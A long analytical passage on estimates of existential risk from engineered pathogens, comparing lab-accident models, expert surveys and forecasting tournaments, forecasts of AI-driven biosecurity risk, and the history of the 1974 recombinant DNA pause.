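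The criticisms are enough to reject Fouchier's figure as an estimate of the overall risk, but they don't establish the higher estimate. That estimate applies an average from ordinary laboratories to unusual ones, and its 5% to 60% range for global spread comes from models rather than observed escapes. The counts behind both estimates are also incomplete. The total of 2,044 laboratory-years includes laboratories at other biosafety levels, because separate figures were not public, so the true rate at level 3 must be higher than 0.2%. Under-reporting would mean the true rate is higher still.

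### Gryphon Scientific's assessment

The US National Institutes of Health commissioned a larger study from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, which delivered a draft in December 2015. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) sets out the study's calculation for seasonal influenza. An infected worker has about a 2% chance of causing a local outbreak, and a local outbreak has about a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic, so about 0.4% of workers' infections lead to a pandemic.

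The remaining factor is the chance of an infection. Gryphon knew of none in about 100 laboratories, mostly at biosafety level 2, over 20 years. To get an absolute figure, its analysts assumed that three had occurred without their knowledge. On that assumption, the 100 laboratories together would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz thought three was probably too few, because a worker who catches seasonal influenza may have no symptoms or may assume the infection came from outside the laboratory.

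Klotz then applied Gryphon's numbers to altered avian influenza, assuming the precautions of a SARS laboratory, where Gryphon put the chance of infection at 0.03 times that in a seasonal influenza laboratory:

0.15% × 0.03 × 0.4% = 1.8 × 10^−7 per laboratory-year

This estimate is more than 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest and about 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's highest. If a pandemic would kill 90 million people, it amounts to about 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that many expected deaths.

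Klotz also objected to the 2% probability assigned to the local-outbreak stage. One published model directly estimated a 10% to 30% chance that an infected person would start a pandemic, so Klotz considered the extra stage unnecessary and thought that removing it would make the risk 50 times higher. Adding a stage doesn't itself cause an error, because correct estimates for both stages would give the same answer as a correct direct estimate. But the staged estimate of 0.4% and the direct estimate of 10% to 30% can't both be right for the same virus in the same population. The extra stage had hidden a disagreement about how easily influenza spreads.

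Gryphon's analysts put little weight on the absolute figures. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that missing data had forced the firm to compare risks with one another instead of measuring them outright. They judged human error to be the main source of accidents. In their model, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one study that measured human error in biological workplaces, which covered bites suffered by veterinary technicians, so they had to take most of their error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

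The United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents and near misses, and apparently no reliable count of its high-containment laboratories. Aviation has collected such reports since the 1970s. Better records would probably narrow the dispute over accident rates considerably, but they would not help estimate the chance that one infection leads to a pandemic or that a pandemic leads to extinction.

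### From accidents to extinction

In the second of their three models, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the accident chain to extinction. They started with the estimate in Gryphon's draft of a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in American research would cause a pandemic, and made three changes.

| Step | Factor | Running result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic from an accident in US research | | 0.002% to 0.1% |
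| Add deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged about as serious as accidents | × 2 | 0.004% to 0.2% |
| Add research abroad, assuming that a quarter is in the United States | × 4 | 0.016% to 0.8% |
| Existential catastrophe, given a pandemic | × 1/10,000 | 1.6 × 10^−8 to 8 × 10^−7 |

Over a century, the final range is about 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500.

The estimate in the first row is less reliable than one might expect from a commissioned study. The passage that Klotz quotes gives a range of one pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years, or 0.02% to 0.13% a year. The upper end is close to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's, but the lower end is ten times higher than theirs. The whole range depends on three infections that nobody had recorded. Multiplying by four assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones, but Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the risk could be higher in countries with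 looser standards.

The third row can at least be compared with experience. A 0.8% annual chance means a 55% chance of at least one pandemic from this research in a century, while 0.016% means about 1.6%. A few decades without such a pandemic would be evidence against the higher rate, but couldn't distinguish the lower rate from zero.

The 1 in 10,000 figure cannot be checked this way. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it "somewhat arbitrary" and also "excessively conservative", meaning that it is probably too low, whereas Fouchier used "conservative" for estimates that he believed were too high. Millett and Snyder-Beattie define existential risk as the death of every human being, but their figure also includes pandemics after which civilisation collapses for good. It also has to serve as an average over accidents and deliberate harm, which may have very different chances of ending in extinction.

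Historical data can't provide a better estimate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 pandemics cause extinction, an analyst would need data on about 30,000 pandemics that didn't, and those would be informative only if they resembled engineered pandemics.

The estimated risk is proportional to this factor, so any error in it changes the result by the same proportion. Raising it to 1 in 100 would put the risk at between 0.016% and 0.8% a century. To reach Ord's 1 in 30 with the highest pandemic rate in the model, about one pandemic in 24 would have to be an existential catastrophe. With the lowest rate, the risk would be below Ord's figure even if every pandemic were an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts his figure must therefore believe that engineered pandemics are exceptionally likely to be existential catastrophes, or that most of the danger comes from outside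 the research the model covers.

### Why there would probably be survivors

A pandemic could kill most people and still be far from causing extinction. If a disease killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, 800,000 would survive, which is 160 times the extinction threshold of 5,000 used in the 2022 forecasting tournament. For the population to fall below that threshold, fewer than one person in 1.6 million could survive.

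Humanity's wide dispersal and medical defences make it unlikely that an engineered pathogen would kill nearly everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that extinction would also require the few survivors to be unable to support themselves or have children. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that some people may have rare genetic resistance, and that natural selection often works against diseases that are both extremely deadly and extremely contagious.

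Past epidemics mostly support this view. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that diseases brought by Europeans killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas, but people survived across both continents. Biologists have confirmed only one mammal extinction from disease, that of a rat species confined to Christmas Island, which is small. However, like the statistics of past epidemics, these cases are much better evidence about natural disease than about engineered pathogens.

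The main reason for doubt is that one or more pathogens might combine with other factors, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider the most plausible route to extinction. A disaster could interrupt the food and power supplies that cities depend on, and a society recovering from one catastrophe has fewer resources to deal with the next. The worst mass extinctions in the fossil record probably involved several stresses that reinforced one another. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe total extinction as "a very high bar" for several threats in combination.

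They conclude that robust probabilities are not possible here because extremely rare events leave little evidence, unprecedented ones can be assessed only by expert judgement, and interacting threats are too complicated for anyone to assign probabilities with confidence. All these difficulties apply to the step from pandemic to extinction. The reasons for expecting survivors make a high probability hard to defend, but they give no grounds for choosing 1 in 10,000 over 1 in a million.

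Permanent collapse requires the survivors and all their descendants to fail to rebuild. It doesn't require anyone to reach the last isolated communities, so most of the arguments above don't apply to it. Civilisation across Europe survived a plague that killed between a quarter and half of the people in the region, which is some evidence of resilience, though at death rates far below the ones in question.

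### Dependent steps and missing routes

Even with good numbers for every stage, a product can be wrong if the stages are connected and the analyst treats them as separate. In Fouchier's calculation, antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infected worker in 20 doesn't notice it, neither measure helps that worker, so together they can reduce the overall risk by at most a factor of 20, however well they work for the other 19. Multiplying the two reductions as if they failed independently makes the result much too low.

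Multiplying the stages can also give too high an estimate when they are connected. Lipsitch and Inglesby reached their figure of 1.4 billion deaths by combining a very high fatality rate with the wide spread of past influenza pandemics. If deadlier diseases tend to spread less well, or if people take stronger precautions against them, that combination is less likely than it would be if fatality and spread were independent. Similarly, an outbreak that looked capable of killing everyone would provoke a far greater effort to stop it than influenza ever has, and a probability of extinction based on ordinary pandemics would not account for that effort.

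Leaving out a route more predictably lowers the estimate, because the total risk is at least as large as the risk from any one route. The second model covers only pandemics that begin with one kind of research. It leaves out engineered organisms from any other source, engineered organisms that destroy crops or ecosystems without causing a human pandemic, and mirror bacteria. The third model includes state weapons programmes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their models as alternative estimates of the same risk, but the second and third cover largely different events, so their estimates should arguably be added together.

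Ignoring the human response can cause an overestimate, and missing a route can cause an underestimate. These errors don't reliably cancel, because nobody knows the size of either. A long, detailed chain may also encourage false confidence, since its author has thought hard about one route and each added stage makes the product smaller.

The published range for the second model reflects none of this. Its top is 50 times its bottom only because the accident rate varies, since the 1 in 10,000 is a single value. If 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million were equally plausible, their average would be about 1 in 300, or 34 times the middle value, because the highest possibility contributes nearly all of it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves argue that greater uncertainty about a very small risk usually means a greater risk. Their choice of one low value for the least certain step therefore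 probably matters more than anything they did with the accident data.

### Thorstad's criticism and the authors' defence

In the blog post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) concludes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible evidence for even these low estimates. Their figures are orders of magnitude below the 1% to 3.3% by 2100 that leading figures in the effective altruism movement have given. Thorstad also points out that Gryphon's report never mentions existential risk, and that the largest death toll Gryphon modelled was 80 million, about 1% of humanity.

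This is a strong objection to citing Gryphon's report as support for the final number, because the report provides a basis for the first step but none for the last. The objection is weaker evidence that the probability assigned to the last step is too high. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the 80 million figure was for outbreaks of unaltered influenza, and other researchers had suggested that a modified pathogen could kill up to a billion people. But a billion deaths would still leave seven billion people alive, so the higher figure does little to justify any particular probability of extinction.

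Thorstad also argues that people underestimate how small probabilities can be. Most events have far less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, so anyone who proposes that number needs an argument for it. Discussing Ord's estimate for natural pandemics, he remarked that nobody would expect 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. A reader replied under the post that he should have considered 10,000 different pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19. The reply applies to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's factor too, since an average over many pandemics depends mostly on the worst of them. But it only explains how the number could be as high as 1 in 10,000, without showing that it is.

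An order-of-magnitude estimate is normally right to within a factor of ten or so. Millett and Snyder-Beattie can reply that they offered only order-of-magnitude guesses, but they also say that the true risk could be many orders of magnitude away, which rather undermines that description.

Their better defence is that they wanted to compare ways of spending money, and a comparison can hold despite large errors. They supposed that $250 billion spent on health systems would reduce extinction risk by 1% of its existing level, and that extinction would eliminate 10^16 years of future life. On the second model, each year of life saved then costs between $31 and $1,600, against at least $250,000 for conventional measures against smaller biological attacks. If the 1 in 10,000 figure were a hundred times too high, preventing extinction would cost $3,100 to $160,000 per year of life saved, which is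 still less than the conventional measures. If the figure were 10,000 times too high, the cost would be $310,000 to $16 million, and preventing extinction would lose that advantage.

The result also depends heavily on counting future people. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5% a year, the cost on the second model rose to between $330,000 and $16 million per year of life, well above the $100,000 they treat as a reasonable limit for health spending in rich countries. With the much higher risk from their informal survey, the cost was $1,300 to $52,000. A government that discounts at this rate would need to know which risk estimate is closer to the truth before deciding whether to choose this spending over ordinary health care.

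## Estimates from experts and forecasters

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their highest estimate from a survey of people's best guesses, and the other high figures for engineered organisms are also judgements. The usefulness of such a figure depends on who gave it and which question they were answering.

### The 2008 Oxford survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers to an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100, filled in by participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk in July 2008. The median estimates were a 2% chance that the single biggest engineered pandemic would cause human extinction, a 10% chance that it would kill at least a billion people, and a 30% chance that it would kill at least a million. For the biggest natural pandemic, the corresponding medians were 0.05%, 5% and 60%.

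Dividing the survey's median estimate for extinction by its median for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a million people suggests that respondents gave such a pandemic roughly a 1 in 15 chance of killing everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance for a pandemic in their accident model. The two sources are much closer on how often pandemics begin. The accident model implies a 1.6% to 55% chance of at least one in a century, and the survey's 30% falls within that range. The respondents' extinction estimate is therefore higher mostly because they were more pessimistic about what happens after a pandemic begins.

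Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some people may have skipped a question because they thought the chance was zero. If a third of the participants had done that, the true median would be the 25th percentile of the recorded answers. They also suspected that the list itself had raised the estimates, because people tend to give a higher total when dangers are named one by one. They don't state how many people answered, and they published no reasons for the answers. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most specialists in infectious disease do. The 2% is best read as the opinion of one interested group in 2008.

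### Ord's estimate of 1 in 30

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over roughly the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Both figures include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so they should be somewhat higher than estimates of extinction alone.

For natural pandemics, Ord uses the survival argument to conclude that a risk as high as 1% a century is unlikely. He gives no comparable calculation for engineered pandemics, but he describes a worsening situation. Biotechnology is advancing quickly, with no fundamental obstacle in sight, and dangerous organisms have escaped even from laboratories with the strictest containment. States have run large biological weapons programmes. As the techniques spread, more people will be able to use them, and a few may want to cause mass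 destruction. Ord's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people in chemical attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has a tiny staff and no effective way of checking that states comply.

Thorstad accepts most of these facts but finds no argument that leads from them to 1 in 30. Ord reports how many scientists worked in the Soviet weapons programme, for example, but leaves out how far it fell short of its goals. Thorstad quotes a leading specialist who judged that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even a single battle. Ord suggests that deterrence might lead a state to develop something that threatened all of humanity, but states already have nuclear weapons for that purpose, which they can aim at specific targets. Thorstad also denies that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. Even if it did, he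 argues, Ord needs to show that someone will have the means to do so, not that someone has the motive.

Some commenters on Thorstad's post objected that he relied too much on the past. One pointed out that Ord's estimate covers most of the century, and that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023. Nobody can have data from 2085, so the lack of it is not reassuring. The Soviet programme was also limited to the science of its time. Another commenter replied that past data could still help, for instance by showing how the number of accidents has changed as costs have fallen. This commenter added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and that it was still unclear how Ord arrived at about 3%.

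The first reader is right that past failures don't limit how high future risk could be. But not knowing what 2085 will be like gives us no more reason to estimate the risk at 1 in 30 than at 1 in 3,000. Thorstad shows that Ord's estimate is a personal judgement that nobody else could reconstruct from the evidence Ord lists, but not that it is wrong. His historical evidence bears only indirectly on whether the estimate is too high.

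### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a much more careful attempt to collect such judgements. It recruited its 89 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. They had either been named superforecasters in a 2015 study or had since been among the best performers in the company's short-range tournaments.

Finding the experts was harder. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, described the process in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers contacted laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked people they knew to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts. Karger calls the result a convenience sample because it consists of people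 willing to spend four months on the project.

Of the 80 experts, 14 specialised in biological risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors and one was a professor, with some people in more than one role. The organisers had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted by readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

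The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. At every stage, participants explained their forecasts in writing.

To encourage honest answers on short-range questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, which is a formula under which people can expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. In one common version, a forecaster who gives an event probability p receives a penalty of

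(p − o)^2

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, reporting p instead adds (p − q)^2 to the average penalty. Someone who says 60% when the truth is 50% loses 0.01. Someone who says 1% when the truth is 0.01% loses only about 0.0001, even though the answer is a hundred times too high. So this rule gives people little reason to work out whether a very small risk is 1% or 0.01%.

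No one could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, so on questions about existential risk, participants gave their own forecasts without a reward and then predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, which the organisers could score. In an earlier experiment described by Karger, 1,500 members of the public answered short-range questions. Those who tried to match superforecasters' answers did about as well as those who earned money for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. This is encouraging, but the technique rewards agreement with superforecasters, so it helps with forecasts for 2100 only if superforecasters are good at making them. The published results rely mainly on the unrewarded forecasts.

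The organisers left the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of these stages because they worried that discussing them might produce dangerous information. They put these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and didn't ask for written reasons. The tournament's best-known biological figures therefore come from these surveys, which were its simplest procedure.

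### What the two groups forecast

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
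| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

These are medians. The figures for the 1% threshold come from the main tournament and the others from the final survey.

The experts' estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen will cause human extinction is 100 times the superforecasters', but the two groups' estimates of the chance that one will kill a tenth of humanity differ by a factor of less than four. Most of the disagreement is about whether a catastrophe of that size would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for the smaller catastrophe implies a chance of about 1 in 80 for the superforecasters and 1 in 3 for the experts. The experts' ratio is hard to reconcile with the reasons for expecting survivors, since more than seven billion people would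 still be alive at the 10% threshold. It makes more sense if they believed that any engineered pathogen able to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill far more.

Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, compared with 73 superforecasters. The experts' median of 1% is the fourth highest of their seven answers, so it is one person's estimate. Even if the seven were a random sample of their field, an interval with at least a 95% chance of containing the field's median would have to run from their lowest answer to their highest.

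Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly, so the gap between the groups widened over four months in the same tournament. Dropouts seem to explain little of this change, since Williams reports the same pattern among people who completed both surveys. Karger and colleagues found that, across the tournament as a whole, neither group materially changed the other's views. This would be puzzling if participants had been ideal reasoners weighing the same evidence, but Karger and colleagues think it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, knowing that events would not soon prove them wrong.

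The format may also have discouraged persuasion. One participant commented under the announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a pandemic question, then often waited over a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Karger read many of the exchanges and found some excellent and some very poor. But poor discussion is only a possible explanation without evidence that longer or better discussion would have closed the gap.

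People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Karger notes that this could reflect either a sensible belief that the world is fragile or a gloomy temperament, and that the data can't distinguish between the two. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every danger. This would support the low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting extinction, but nobody has been able to test that.

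The wording of a question may affect estimates more than any of this. Readers of the announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since many experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 1,000. Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

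### Why the groups agreed more about pathways

The organisers also asked how many disasters of particular kinds would happen by 2050. The origin of an outbreak can remain in dispute, so they planned to count outbreaks by probability. If a panel later gave an outbreak a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory, that outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event.

| Expected number of events by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
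|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escape that kills more than 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Biological weapon that kills more than 1,000 people | 2 | 3.4 |
| Biological weapon that kills more than 100,000 people | 0.19 | 0 |

The experts expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than the superforecasters did, and no attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, yet they put the risk of extinction 100 times higher. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Alternatively, the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system acting on its own, which the questions about states and non-state groups did not cover.

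The estimates also cover different periods. Someone who expects most of the danger to come after 2050 can forecast no large attack before then and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 without contradiction. A median of zero also doesn't reflect any higher numbers given by a minority.

The two groups probably agree more on the pathway questions mainly because those questions concern things that have happened before. Both groups could look up past laboratory escapes or Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War, and adjust from there. Extinction by an engineered pathogen offers no such starting point. Karger points to a similar pattern in the forecasts for asteroids and other natural causes of extinction, where history supplies a plausible base rate and the two groups gave nearly identical answers of about 0.004%. This explanation doesn't fit every forecast, since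 the experts put extinction by a natural pathogen at more than five times the superforecasters' figure. But it fits the medians for engineered pathogens, where the groups stay fairly close until they are asked about extinction.

Agreement about pathways therefore supports either total only modestly. Two people can agree exactly on how often a biological attack will kill 1,000 people and still differ by a factor of 100 on how often one will kill everyone.

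### The 2025 accuracy check

By 2025, the answers were known to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects that included biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters and specialists in the relevant field were almost equally accurate on these questions, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

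Superforecasters' record on short-range questions had been the best reason to prefer their low estimates of extinction, but they had no clear advantage on these 38 questions. The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-range risk were all close to zero. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives almost no help in choosing between 0.01% and 1%.

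Surviving to 2100 would reveal little about which estimate was more accurate. Humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the century if the risk of extinction by 2100 is 1%, and a 99.99% chance if the risk is 0.01%. Someone who began by treating the two estimates as equally plausible should therefore favour the lower one after a safe century by odds of only about 1.01 to 1. Researchers can learn more from smaller events that forecasters expect to precede a catastrophe. The next large group of forecasting questions resolves in 2030.

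### Forecasts that depend on a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute has since collected conditional forecasts, as Williams had suggested. In 2025 it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median of 0.3% among the experts. The experts then forecast the risk again, assuming that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. Their median rose to 1.5% in the scenario where a model matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar answers.

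For any one forecaster, these numbers have to fit together. Writing E for the epidemic and C for the condition,

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

If P(E) is 0.3% and P(E given C) is 1.5%, then P(C) can't be more than 20%, even if there is no risk without C. Group medians need not satisfy this limit exactly, but most participants did expect C to hold only after 2030. But the institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that C already held by April 2025, because OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists.

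By the participants' own reasoning, that discovery should have moved the estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%, though not necessarily all the way. They may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be much more useful in a real laboratory, and might have given a figure lower than 1.5% had they known that a model could pass without being much more useful there.

The participants also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI had given half of non-experts a specified dangerous ability, the experts' median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies had also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On those figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Nobody has measured this effect, and the forecast does not address whether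 companies and governments will adopt the safeguards.

In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a different group of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of a randomised trial. The trial tested whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to the models to succeed. About 5% did, which was no better than the group with only the internet.

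Before they knew this, the participants gave a median forecast of 0.3% for the chance of a large outbreak of human origin in 2028, though a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Afterwards the median was 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The initial median matches the 0.3% from the earlier study, but this is partly a coincidence because the definition here was broader and also counted outbreaks with at least $1 trillion in damage.

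The range narrowed considerably in the second round, but by then the participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial, and they may have converged by following the group. When Parry and colleagues asked participants to imagine a future trial in which newer models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast rose to 0.7%. The surveys therefore found effects in the same direction, and the second gives some reason to think that high test scores alone had made the experts too worried about the models of 2025, though trial results for those models are weak evidence about later ones.

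An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one person in 80,000 worldwide. None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk, and neither study required participants to estimate how often such an epidemic would grow into something worse.

### RAND's questions about mirror life

Forecasters have also begun making predictions about mirror life. The RAND Forecasting Initiative opened the topic to support a study of the scientific milestones towards mirror life and how regulation might alter that path. It introduces the topic with two questions, both with a deadline of 31 December 2030. The first is whether any major international non-governmental funder will adopt a policy that restricts mirror biology research or requires oversight of it. The second is whether government agencies in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom will place such research under their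 rules for work that could be used for both good and harm.

Both questions are about policy, not the likelihood that mirror bacteria will harm anyone. They are easier to answer and score than questions about harm, because it will be clear by 2031 whether funders and governments have acted. The answers could help an analyst judge whether anyone will ever create mirror bacteria, but they don't provide a probability for what would happen if someone did.

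### Published estimates compared

Williams lists two further estimates for biological risk. In 2021, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gave a 0.17% chance that world population would fall by more than 95%. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) gave 0.01% for what they call an infinite impact. The annual rates in the table are averages over each period.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Average annual chance |
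|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | About 100 years from 2020 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction by the biggest engineered pandemic | 2008 to 2100 | 2% | 1 in 4,600 |
| Tournament, biorisk experts | Extinction by an engineered pathogen | 2022 to 2100 | 1% | 1 in 7,800 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by an engineered pathogen | 2022 to 2100 | 0.01% | 1 in 780,000 |
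| Tournament, biorisk experts | At least 10% of humanity killed by an engineered pathogen | 2022 to 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | At least 10% of humanity killed by an engineered pathogen | 2022 to 2100 | 0.8% | 1 in 9,700 |
| Metaculus | World population falls by more than 95%, biological causes | 2021 to 2100 | 0.17% | 1 in 46,000 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Infinite impact, biological causes | 2015 to 2115 | 0.01% | 1 in 1 million |
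| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, attacks and wars | Extinction | Per year | 1.9 × 10^−6 | 1 in 530,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, accidents and misuse | Existential catastrophe | Per year | 1.6 × 10^−8 to 8 × 10^−7 | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.2 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |

As an annual rate, the 2008 survey's 2% is about 115 times Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate from attacks and wars, and between 270 and 14,000 times their estimate from accidents and misuse. The estimate from the tournament's biorisk experts is close to the survey's. The superforecasters' estimate is within a factor of two of both the attacks-and-wars estimate and the top of the accident range. This agreement is weaker evidence for a low risk than it seems, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie published their models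 five years before the tournament and some participants may have known the figures. Both the modellers and the superforecasters also had to guess how often a disaster with survivors would escalate to extinction.

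## Earlier warnings about engineered organisms

No one could confirm a forecast of human extinction after it came true, but anyone can check what followed past warnings. In 1974 a group of biologists warned about recombinant DNA. In 2001 a soil ecologist testified that an engineered bacterium could have killed the world's land plants. No disaster followed either warning. Whether that should make people less worried about new warnings depends on why nothing happened. The danger may have been small, precautions may have worked, or the organism may never have left the laboratory.

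### The 1974 pause

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources. In one early experiment they linked DNA from a frog to DNA from a bacterium, and *Escherichia coli*, which normally lives in the human gut, copied the combination reliably. Some of the researchers feared that bacteria carrying new gene combinations might spread them widely, though they had no evidence that any of the experiments was dangerous.

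In 1973, scientists in the field voted at a Gordon Conference, a specialist scientific meeting, to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks of engineered organisms. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the academy's panel recommended that scientists postpone certain experiments until the risks had been adequately assessed, that the National Institutes of Health set up a committee to draft guidelines, and that experts meet at an international conference.

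The biochemist Paul Berg had convened the group in April 1974, and its open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* that July. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the pause covered only the experiments the group considered most dangerous, which were those with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

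About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They could not find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them, and they did not know whether doing them was safe. They chose containment, which reduces a danger even when nobody knows how large it is. Almost everyone accepted that each experiment needed both physical barriers and biological ones, such as strains that survive poorly outside a laboratory. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out the agreed principles, and the National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only federally funded researchers. Congress considered extending them to industry but never did, and companies followed them voluntarily.

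### What later experience settled

Over the next few years the fear faded. By about 1978, researchers in the United States had done more than 250 studies with recombinant molecules, and members of the group behind the letter wrote that their view of the risks had changed strikingly. The National Institutes of Health paid for experiments to assess the risks. It revised its guidelines substantially in December 1978 and then about every three months. The National Academies later reported that the alleged hazards had not materialised in research since 1979, and that scientists could by then do most experiments at the lowest level of containment.

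Even if none of the first 250 investigations caused any harm, that record alone couldn't rule out a risk of around 1% per investigation. If each had carried a 1.2% chance of causing harm, there would still have been a 5% chance that none did. The record would be even weaker evidence against a catastrophe that might happen once in a million investigations.

The safety record after the agency relaxed the rules is better evidence. While containment was strict, a clean record could have meant either that the organisms were harmless or that the barriers worked. Once most of the work had moved to the lowest containment level, the barriers could explain less of the clean record. The experience is therefore evidence that joining DNA from different species does not in itself make bacteria dangerous, or at least not often enough for anyone to have noticed.

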